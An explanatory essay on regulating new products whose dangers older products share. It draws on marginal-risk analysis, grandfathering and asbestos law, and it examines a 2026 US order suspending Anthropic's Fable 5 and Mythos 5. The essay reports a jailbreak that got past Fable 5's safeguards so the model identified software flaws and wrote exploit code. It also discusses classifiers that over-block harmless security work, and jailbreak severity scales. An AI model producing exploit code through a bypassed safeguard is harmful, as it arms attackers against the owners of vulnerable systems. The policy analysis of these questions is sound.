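# Regulating a Dangerous Capability That Older, Widely Available Systems Already Have

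## What it means to restrict a new product for a danger that old ones share

Regulators often face a new product whose main danger also exists in older, widely used products. This has happened with industrial chemicals, power plants, cars, guns, cigarettes, drugs and exported computers, and more recently with artificial intelligence. Regulating everything at once is expensive and provokes opposition, so legislators often restrict only the new product. Critics then question whether this does any good. In June 2026, for instance, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the AI company Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, but Fortune (2026) reported that its less powerful models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) contains the usual complaint that the capability worrying officials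 was "widely available from other models". The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim may still be true.

A few terms recur in these disputes. The *existing stock* is everything people have already bought, installed or downloaded when a restriction begins. *Grandfathering* means exempting products that were on the market before a set date from a rule that binds later ones. It is one form of what economists call *vintage-differentiated regulation*, which also includes rules that are more lenient on old products without exempting them. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) finds such rules in many areas of American law, from air and water statutes to building codes. *Substitution* occurs when a new product becomes hard to get and users turn to an older or unrestricted one.

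*Absolute risk* is the harm a product could do, whatever else is available. *Marginal risk* is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do without it. A chatbot that accurately describes pandemic pathogens may add much less marginal risk than absolute risk, because the same facts are on the public internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and sets out six steps for estimating marginal risk: name the threat and who is behind it, establish how much of that risk exists without the new model, list the existing defenses, look for evidence of what the model adds, assess how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions. The paper checks seven published studies of AI misuse against those steps and finds six incomplete.

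"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of two misuses and reaches opposite conclusions. It rates the risk from automated discovery of software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. That judgment applies to the models of early 2024, not to later ones. It rates the risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but AI models let people with no skill make them.

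Marginal risk can only be measured against a *baseline*, a state of the world used for comparison. Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one baseline, such as the status quo or a hypothetical world in which the developer released the same model under tighter control. The choice of baseline can determine the answer in advance. The baseline can also shift over time. If regulators compare each product only with the last one released, each increase in risk may look small while the total risk grows, an effect known as *baseline creep*.

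### Terms from AI

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It loses that label as more capable models appear, but remains part of the existing stock. A trained model consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. A *closed model* runs only on computers that its developer controls or authorizes, so the developer can monitor or withdraw access.

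Whether an old model is closed or open-weight matters a great deal for what counts as stock. A government can order a developer to switch off a closed model, but such an order cannot remove copies of an open-weight model from private disks. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. Websites can delete the models they host. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this deters many casual users, though motivated ones can still find a copy that someone else has kept.

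A *safeguard* is a measure that keeps users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or putting a filter in front of it. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Users of an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, since training the model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training altogether, as Tse and colleagues note.

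### The futility argument

The case against restricting only the new product goes roughly like this:

1. An older product, already available, gives people the same dangerous capability.
2. Those who would misuse the new product can use the old one instead.
3. So restricting the new product prevents nothing.
4. The new product has benefits, and the restriction takes them away.
5. So the restriction has a cost and no return.

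Comparing how both products perform the same task can test the claim that the capability is already available. But as the Photoshop example shows, a capability can be available to experts and out of reach for nearly everyone else. Tse and colleagues word the condition more carefully when they write that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities "already cheap and accessible elsewhere".

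Researchers can also test whether misusers turn to the old product, though usually only afterwards, using evidence such as sales figures, police seizures and crime records. The claim about lost benefits is testable in principle but hard to test in practice, because benefits that nobody received leave few records.

The argument that a restriction prevents nothing because misusers can use the old product holds only if everyone who can switch does, and if the old product works just as well for them. Some would-be misusers will not bother to switch, and others will switch but do less damage. A simple formula shows how much this matters.

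### How much harm is left after people switch

Suppose that when regulators restrict the new product, a share *q* of would-be misusers switch to the old one and the rest give up. Suppose also that the old product is *e* times as effective for their purpose. Then a fraction *qe* of the harm still happens, and

share of harm prevented = 1 − *qe*

Suppose 100 people would each do one unit of harm with the new product. After the restriction, 20 of them give up and 80 switch to the old product, which is 0.9 times as effective. Those who switch do 80 × 0.9 = 72 units of harm, so the restriction prevents 28 units: 20 because some people gave up, and 8 because the rest used a less effective product. In risk assessment, the 100 units are the new product's absolute risk and the 28 units are its marginal risk.

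The futility argument is exactly right only if 1 − *qe* is zero. As long as the old product is no better for doing harm than the new one (*e* is at most 1), this requires *q* and *e* to both equal 1, meaning that every misuser switches and the old product is just as effective. If 95% of misusers switch to something 95% as effective, the restriction still prevents almost a tenth of the harm. That reduction matters a lot if the misuse could kill thousands of people, but it may not justify the cost of inspectors if the misuse is only a nuisance.

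*e* can also be greater than 1. If everyone switches to an old product that is 1.5 times as harmful as the new one, the formula gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which means the restriction has raised total harm by 50%.

The formula ignores time, though a restriction that people get around after three years still leaves three years in which someone might build a defense. It also treats the stock of older products as fixed, whereas cars rust and gun parts break, so switching to them ought to get harder with time. (A downloaded file does not wear out, so AI is a harder case than cars in this respect.) The formula also omits lost benefits, so a restriction that prevents 28 units of harm could still do more harm than good. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their own framework also lacks a way to weigh the benefits of an open release against its marginal risk.

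Using one *q* for everybody also hides who gives up. If the 20 who give up are bored teenagers and the 80 who switch are professionals, the restriction has probably prevented much less than 28% of the harm people were worried about.

### Huber's old-new division

Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983) is the classic account of why law treats old and new dangers differently. Huber observed that Congress prefers *standard setting* for old risks, which lets a firm operate without asking permission, though an agency may later require it to improve. For new risks Congress prefers *screening*, which requires the firm to get permission first. The federal workplace safety agency sets standards and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) screens, even though the two deal with chemically similar poisons.

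The choice of procedure assigns the burden of proof before anyone has looked at the product. Under standard setting, the agency must prove that a risk is significant and pay for the research, and the firm benefits from delay because it can keep selling. Under screening, the firm must prove safety and pay for the tests, and delay uses up the life of its patents. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that needs $20 million of tests for a license but is expected to earn its maker only $19 million. Nobody will submit it, however safe it is. Standard-setting laws also tend to limit the cost of compliance, which screening laws rarely do.

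Huber thinks Congress does this because legislators believe it is cheaper to keep out a unit of new risk than to remove a unit of old risk. Removing an old risk costs money and takes away things people are used to, while keeping a new product out only forgoes an opportunity, and the people who would have gained from it do not know what they missed. In a law review article of the same year, quoted at length in *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan, 2003), he wrote that the people who bear such losses "may be neither identifiable nor self-aware". Huber rejects the explanation that old risks are better understood, since people in the business remain unsure even about asbestos and wood fires.

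Huber thought that barring a new product could increase danger, because new products mostly "substitute for" old ones and people would go back to whatever they used before. The United States had banned the sweetener cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada had done the reverse. One of the two countries must have banned the safer sweetener, but once the FDA had found both to be carcinogens, it had no legal power to consider which was safer. Huber wanted a single agency to judge all the products that replace one another by roughly the same criteria, with the old risk as the benchmark, which is the same idea as marginal risk.

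How widely the argument applies depends on Huber's claim that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer than the old ones they replace". Where he is right, *e* is above 1 and restricting the new product does harm. But if the new product is dangerous because it is more capable, *e* is below 1 and the restriction prevents some harm, although perhaps not much.

Wansley's *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) describes nearly the opposite failure. His examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars, which American agencies had been slow to regulate. An agency needs a good deal of information to justify a rule, so it waits, and meanwhile the young industry consolidates and gets better at resisting regulation. The two accounts are probably compatible, since Huber mostly writes about products that need a license before sale and Wansley about products that could reach the market without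 one. But Wansley's account gives a reason to restrict a product while it is new that has nothing to do with prejudice against novelty, because the product will become part of the existing stock and may never be as easy to regulate again.

### Reasons for sparing the old

The respectable argument for grandfathering is that building a pollution filter into a new plant is often cheaper than fitting one to an old plant. Stavins accepts this but calls it a short-term view. A strict rule for new equipment raises its price, so owners keep their old equipment longer. If newer equipment was going to be cleaner anyway, a stricter rule can temporarily increase total pollution. Exempting old equipment may therefore help keep it in use, although legislators tend to assume it will disappear by itself.

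The reliance argument, as Hsu (2006) presents it, is that people invested under the old rules and a government should not change them midway. This has some force for an owner who has spent a fortune on a plant, but less for a newcomer who must meet the strict standard while competing with a neighbor who need not. Reliance also seems a better argument for giving owners time than for exempting them forever, and Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, conclude that fairness cannot justify grandfathering without significant limits. Varadarajan draws a compromise from zoning law, where a city can let an owner keep a billboard that breaks a new rule long enough to recover the investment, then require its removal.

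The other reasons are political. Existing firms have lobbyists, unlike firms that do not exist yet. Stavins points out that existing firms may welcome a strict rule for newcomers because it keeps competitors out, and that environmentalists often support it as at least a symbol of progress. A rule that closes an old plant also has more visible losers than one that prevents a new plant from being built, because the old plant already has workers and a member of Congress who represents them.

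This explains exemptions better than it justifies them. Their best defense is that some laws would not pass without them, which Varadarajan grants. But exemptions are hard to remove later, when the firms that benefit from them have even more reason to defend them. Two bills introduced in Congress in 1998 would have ended the exemption for old coal-fired power plants, and both failed against the opposition of power companies and their allies.

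## The 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days, from June 12 to June 30, 2026. Few disputes test the futility argument so directly, because Anthropic gave older models the same task that had alarmed officials and published which ones succeeded. The results favored the company but did not settle the dispute, because officials also feared something the tests could not measure.

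### One model sold as two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. At the launch, Anthropic warned that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "to cause serious damage".

Fable 5 was the public version. Anthropic added *classifiers*, separate AI systems that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

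Mythos 5 came without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend computer networks or run critical software. Members had been using a forerunner, Mythos Preview, since April. About 200 firms had access through the program, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

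The safety of the public version therefore depended heavily on the classifiers. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made some progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks entirely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch people using them.

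### From the Amazon report to the return of both models

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers bypassed a safeguard on Fable 5 and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one of them, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the government (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

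David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. These accounts are compatible, since Anthropic could have refused because it found the evidence weak.

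The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The department told the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the shutdown covered Americans too.

Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Bove puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also allowed foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic to use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government had restored the version with fewer safeguards first, but only for vetted organizations, which do not need a filter to stop them from attacking targets such as power companies.

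Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1.

### What older models could do

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two comparisons. In the first, many less capable models could also identify the software flaws in the Amazon report. Those models included Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.

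The second concerned the code that demonstrated how to exploit a single flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. The models it names are Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the task was not demanding by the standards of mid-2026.

For the behavior in the Amazon report, the old product was about as effective as the new one, so *e* in the formula 1 − *qe* was close to 1. Switching was also easy, since anyone who lost Fable 5 on June 12 could open GPT-5.5 that evening. Kimi K2.7 is the most important example on the lists because nobody could have recalled it.

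Some caution is warranted because Anthropic ran the tests itself while a product worth a great deal of money was switched off. It published no success rates, costs or numbers of attempts, and an attacker would care whether a model finds a flaw on the first try or the fiftieth. Anthropic's account also shifted a little. On June 12 it described "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" without mentioning the exploit code, which it acknowledged on June 30. It then called what the bypass had reached "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That seems to understate the exploit code, since Anthropic's own list of what Fable 5 should block, published in early July, includes exploit development.

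Outside opinion mostly agreed with the company that the findings were modest. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* calls it an "oddity" of the decision that the capabilities in the report were not cutting-edge. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

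### What the bypass might have unlocked

The government's better argument is that stripping the cybersecurity safeguards from Fable 5 exposes a more dangerous model than stripping the safeguards from GPT-5.5 does. Fable 5 without those safeguards is Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself had advertised as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The comparison tests do not address this argument. Amazon's researchers had got past one safeguard within days of the launch, and according to CyberScoop, their report convinced officials that jailbreaks reaching Fable 5's more dangerous abilities would soon follow.

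Sacks made the strongest public version of this case. He described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides and said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents these statements alongside Anthropic's description of a narrow jailbreak and a few minor flaws. Sacks also pointed to Anthropic's own warnings, saying on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". That is Sacks's paraphrase, but Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because of what it could do, and officials understandably believed the company.

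So Anthropic was largely arguing about what the bypass had shown, and the government about what it might give access to. Both could be right, since the flaws in the report may have added no marginal risk, while full access to the underlying model would have added a lot.

The disagreement depends on how much the bypass raises the chance that criminals will get full access to the underlying model. As a made-up example, suppose that such access would let them do 1,000 units more harm than they could with older models. If news of the bypass raises the chance of such access from 1% to 3%, leaving Fable 5 on sale adds 20 units of expected harm, even though the bypass itself did none. If the chance rises only to 1.01%, leaving it on sale adds just 0.1 units, and switching off a popular product looks disproportionate. Testing GPT-5.5 on the flaws that Amazon found gives no information about that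 chance.

Anthropic replied that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It calls this a *safety margin*, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets some of these probably harmless requests through but does not unlock the harmful behavior the classifiers are meant to prevent. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that fairly describes CAISI's findings, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had judged inadequate.

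On the other side, Anthropic had said on June 12 that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that more limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk fields. The public evidence favors Anthropic on this question too, though less clearly than on the first, and most of it comes from Anthropic. Officials had three days between the launch and the order, and CAISI's verdict on the new safeguards came later. That makes a brief precautionary shutdown easier to defend than a lasting ban would have been.

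### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what Americans may send abroad. Rozenshtein calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Until then, the rules had affected AI mainly by restricting chip exports.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs. The bureau had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

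If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the export regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. This is how the order could apply to a French engineer in San Francisco. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

The harder question is what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

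- **The weights.** These are plainly technology, but they never leave the servers when a customer uses the model. A control on them would mainly hit Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the safeguard.
- **The model's answers.** An answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing tools for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the running model.** This fits the order as Anthropic described it, but export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

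Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical, and it could draw on the letter itself, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce's letter refers to the models rather than to particular answers, so the second theory fits it badly. As for access, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Fable users never see the weights or the source code, and the bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release.

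Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a process called *distillation*. The essay compares this with ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled person can reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the regulations exclude that version from deemed exports. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but distilling a model may be much more practical than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic had itself complained about distillation by foreign laboratories.

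The essay also notes that Commerce barred foreign nationals of all countries, even though the provision it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including Russia and China. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended the shutdown without settling whether using a model is an export.

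### Comparable models that stayed on sale

Export law's version of the futility argument is the principle of *foreign availability*, which holds that a control serves no purpose when buyers can get comparable goods from sources it does not reach. Anthropic's complaint went further, because GPT-5.5 was an American product that the same department could have restricted on the same day. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

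Some people suspected that a grudge against Anthropic was behind the June order. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under George W. Bush, complained in a post reported by CyberScoop that the bureau behind the order had "a permissive policy" on selling advanced AI chips to China. Fable's safeguards were also not unusually weak. The research organization FAR.AI compared four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found two of them far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

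The different treatment may still have been reasonable. GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in the Amazon report, but nobody was suggesting that it had Mythos-level abilities behind its safeguards, and weak safeguards matter less on a weaker model. On June 26, at the administration's request, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers approved by the administration. The government thus sought to limit the newest models from both companies while older ones stayed on sale. That looks more like a policy on frontier models than a vendetta, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order.

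A policy made this way is still hard for a company to plan around. Earlier in June the president had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary pre-release review of new models, but officials had not finished working out how it would operate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company" who could have the newest models. Anthropic said that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That is probably true of a rule about any narrow jailbreak, but it would not follow from a rule limited to models that, without their safeguards, are well ahead of everything else on the market.

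The order may also have sent customers elsewhere. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) describe the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on June 13 as "the market's reply". Z.ai can hardly have built the model overnight, so the order can at most have influenced the release's timing and advertising. They argue more persuasively that the order gave foreign businesses a reason to prefer models they could download, because it showed that they could lose access to an American model on a Friday evening.

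### The new filter and its cost

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained another classifier to target the behavior described in the Amazon report. It stops that technique more than 99% of the time. When the technique gets through, Fable 5 may give some information, though Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic has not said how much more often. Some security professionals had already complained that the original safeguards blocked ordinary defensive work. The change will probably hinder them most, because looking for flaws to fix resembles looking for flaws to exploit.

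The filter's benefit is less clear. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which is on both of Anthropic's lists of models that could do what the Amazon report described. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse some requests. But for those particular flaws, the filter may do little more than change which Claude model finds them. If the filter has much value, it must come from making the underlying model's stronger abilities harder to reach.

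In early July Anthropic published a fuller account of what it wants Fable 5 to block. It classes finding flaws that "other widely available models cannot" find as high-risk, which the classifiers should stop, and finding flaws that other models or tools can already find as low-risk, much of which Anthropic would rather allow. This marginal-risk test, applied to each request, must be difficult to apply, since a classifier has to allow or block a request before anyone knows which flaw the model will find. That probably explains some of the harmless requests it blocks.

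### Scoring a jailbreak

One reason the two sides talked past each other is that they had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. On June 30 Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four measures:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, reach the same result | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
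| Breadth of capability gain | It works for one narrow target | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

The July draft adds the four scores to give a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 ("Informational") to CJS-4 ("Critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but cannot lower it.

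Capability gain matters more than the other three factors, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon bypass would presumably have scored zero or close to it, and a government using the scale would have had little reason to act. The company drafted the scale just after this dispute, and the scale would have decided it in the company's favor.

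That does not make the standard wrong. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar one four days before Anthropic did. The paper suggests judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and independent work by the model, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain it. Capabilities that are already available rate low on danger. The main difference is that CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and test it against models from across the industry, so that developers would not judge their own products.

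Anthropic's draft scale is better suited to rating what a jailbreak has been shown to do than what it might make possible. The breadth criterion covers some of that potential, but only if someone has already found that the technique works on other tasks. The draft lists several reasons for raising a jailbreak's level, and the closest to the government's concern is that it could combine with other known jailbreaks into something worse. The scale has no obvious place for a jailbreak that has done nothing harmful but suggests that the safeguards are weaker than everyone thought.

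The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month would have scored as serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak scores zero today, even though the model behaves the same way, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

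A capability gain of zero seems right for Log4Shell, because since 2021 attackers have been able to learn about the flaw anywhere and defenders have become able to detect it. In other cases, attackers may gain the knowledge before defenders can detect its use. If several widely available models learn to break into hospital networks, a jailbreak that makes a new model do the same will show little capability gain, though the hospitals are no safer than before. Capability gain measures only what the latest jailbreak adds, so a regulator that looked at nothing else would miss the danger that had already built up and be open to baseline creep.

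By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for AI jailbreaks similar to CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

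## Chemicals already on the market when testing laws arrived

Anthropic compared Fable 5 with older models in less than three weeks. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, a similar comparison was impossible for most industrial chemicals because nobody had properly tested the old ones. The act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over chemicals in general commerce, but left pesticides, food, drugs and cosmetics to other laws. About 62,000 substances were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. They went onto a list called the *inventory*, which made them *existing chemicals*. Anyone who wanted to make a substance not on the list had to notify the EPA first.

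### Two tracks

GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how both tracks worked. For a new chemical:

1. The company sent the EPA a notice at least 90 days before starting production. It gave the chemical's identity, planned volume, uses and likely exposures, and any test results the company already had.
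2. EPA staff used computer models to compare the molecule with similar ones that someone had tested.
3. About 80% of notices went no further than this first screening. The rest got a fuller review.
4. If the EPA had too little information to judge a chemical that might be dangerous or widely used, it could restrict or block production until the company supplied data.
5. If the agency did nothing within the review period, the company could begin.

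The company did not have to test anything. Only about 15% of notices included health or safety data, since a test could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This was a weak form of what Huber called screening, because the company had to notify the agency before selling its product but did not have to prove that the product was safe.

Before companies had to test an existing chemical, the EPA had to issue a formal rule showing that the available data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. The agency therefore often needed evidence of danger, or at least of exposure, before it could require tests. Issuing such a rule took between two and ten years.

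Restricting an existing chemical was harder still. The EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable after weighing costs and benefits, choose the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and support both with evidence that would withstand a court challenge.

By 2005 the agency had ordered tests on fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals and reviewed about 2% of the 62,000 internally. It had restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Congress had written the PCB ban into the act itself. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* testimony of 2013 still listed five, and the number had not changed when Congress amended the act in 2016.

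Five out of 62,000 is one in 12,400. By contrast, the EPA's reviews led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals, or about one in nine. That figure slightly overstates how strictly the EPA treated new chemicals, because the 3,500 include some 1,600 notices that companies withdrew and many orders that only required protective measures at work. The 62,000 also included many obscure substances that few people encountered. But the record was poor even for the chemicals that mattered most. In 1998 the EPA looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts above a million pounds a year. It found all six for 7% of them and none for 43%.

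### How asbestos kept its old uses and lost its new ones

Asbestos is a fibrous, heat-resistant mineral that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Its harms are among the best documented of any chemical. The EPA spent ten years preparing a rule and reviewed more than 100 studies. In July 1989 it issued a ban on almost all asbestos products, to take effect in three stages ending in 1996. The agency expected the ban to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting future benefits, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

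Asbestos companies sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the rule. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos is dangerous. He objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban only with no further regulation, and had not worked out what milder measures would achieve. The agency had even declined to compare the ban with a workplace that used dust controls already on the market. In the court's view, this baseline inflated the ban's benefits.

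The court also objected to the costs. Banning asbestos-cement pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The objection was reasonable for pipe, but the court's calculation is questionable. It criticized the EPA for counting only deaths prevented over thirteen years, which is far too short for a disease that takes decades to appear, and then used figures from the same thirteen years to argue that the ban cost too much.

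The strongest part of the opinion concerns substitution. Builders who could not buy asbestos pipe would mostly have bought plastic (PVC) or iron pipe. The EPA admitted that making PVC pipe might carry a similar cancer risk for the individual worker, but it had refused to study the substitutes. Nearly all buyers would have switched (*q* close to 1), and *e* might also have been close to 1, so by the formula 1 − *qe* the pipe ban might have prevented very little harm. The court reasoned that "a death is a death", so the agency had to consider a substitute's danger once someone produced credible evidence of it, though it did not have to test every substitute.

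The EPA had a stronger case for banning asbestos in brakes, which accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths it expected to prevent. Manufacturers already fitted most new vehicles with asbestos-free brakes, and the court thought a ban for new vehicles looked reasonable. Cars already on the road were harder to deal with because their braking systems had been designed around asbestos, and an expert study commissioned by the EPA warned that substitutes might not be safe in them. These cars kept up the demand for asbestos brakes.

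The court did let the EPA keep its ban on future uses. The act covered any chemical that "will present" an unreasonable risk, and the judges held that this allowed the agency to ban products nobody had invented yet, even though it could not calculate their costs and benefits. EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices* lists the surviving bans, which cover flooring felt, rollboard, three kinds of paper, and uses that began after 1989. A company could therefore keep selling asbestos pipe but needed special permission to introduce a new asbestos product, even a safer one.

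After the ruling, the EPA stopped trying to ban chemicals under the act, according to Rothschild (2024) in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. American asbestos consumption nevertheless fell to less than 0.1% of its early-1970s peak. The surviving ban can explain only a little of this decline, since it did not cover the main products. Lawsuits by injured workers, much stricter limits on workplace dust and decent substitutes probably caused most of the decline. The ban on new uses also did not cover uses that had existed in 1989 and later died out. Companies could revive these without the EPA's approval until 2019, when the agency closed the gap with a separate rule.

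### The 2016 amendments and the ban on chrysotile

In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable. The agency also had to review existing chemicals on a schedule. For new chemicals, it had to reach a decision before production could begin, so a company could no longer start production simply because 90 days had passed.

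GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals. For the first ten existing chemicals, it decided on time what each review would cover and then missed all but one of the later deadlines.

The first restriction under the new process covered chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos companies still imported. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) banned its remaining uses. The largest was in eight plants that made chlorine and caustic soda by passing electricity through salt water, with asbestos diaphragms to keep the two products apart. The plants were between 42 and 83 years old and held about a third of US production capacity.

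Firms with several plants got five years to convert the first, eight for the second and twelve for the third, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. The rule banned most asbestos gaskets after two years. It does not cover asbestos already installed in buildings, which Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, describes as still unregulated.

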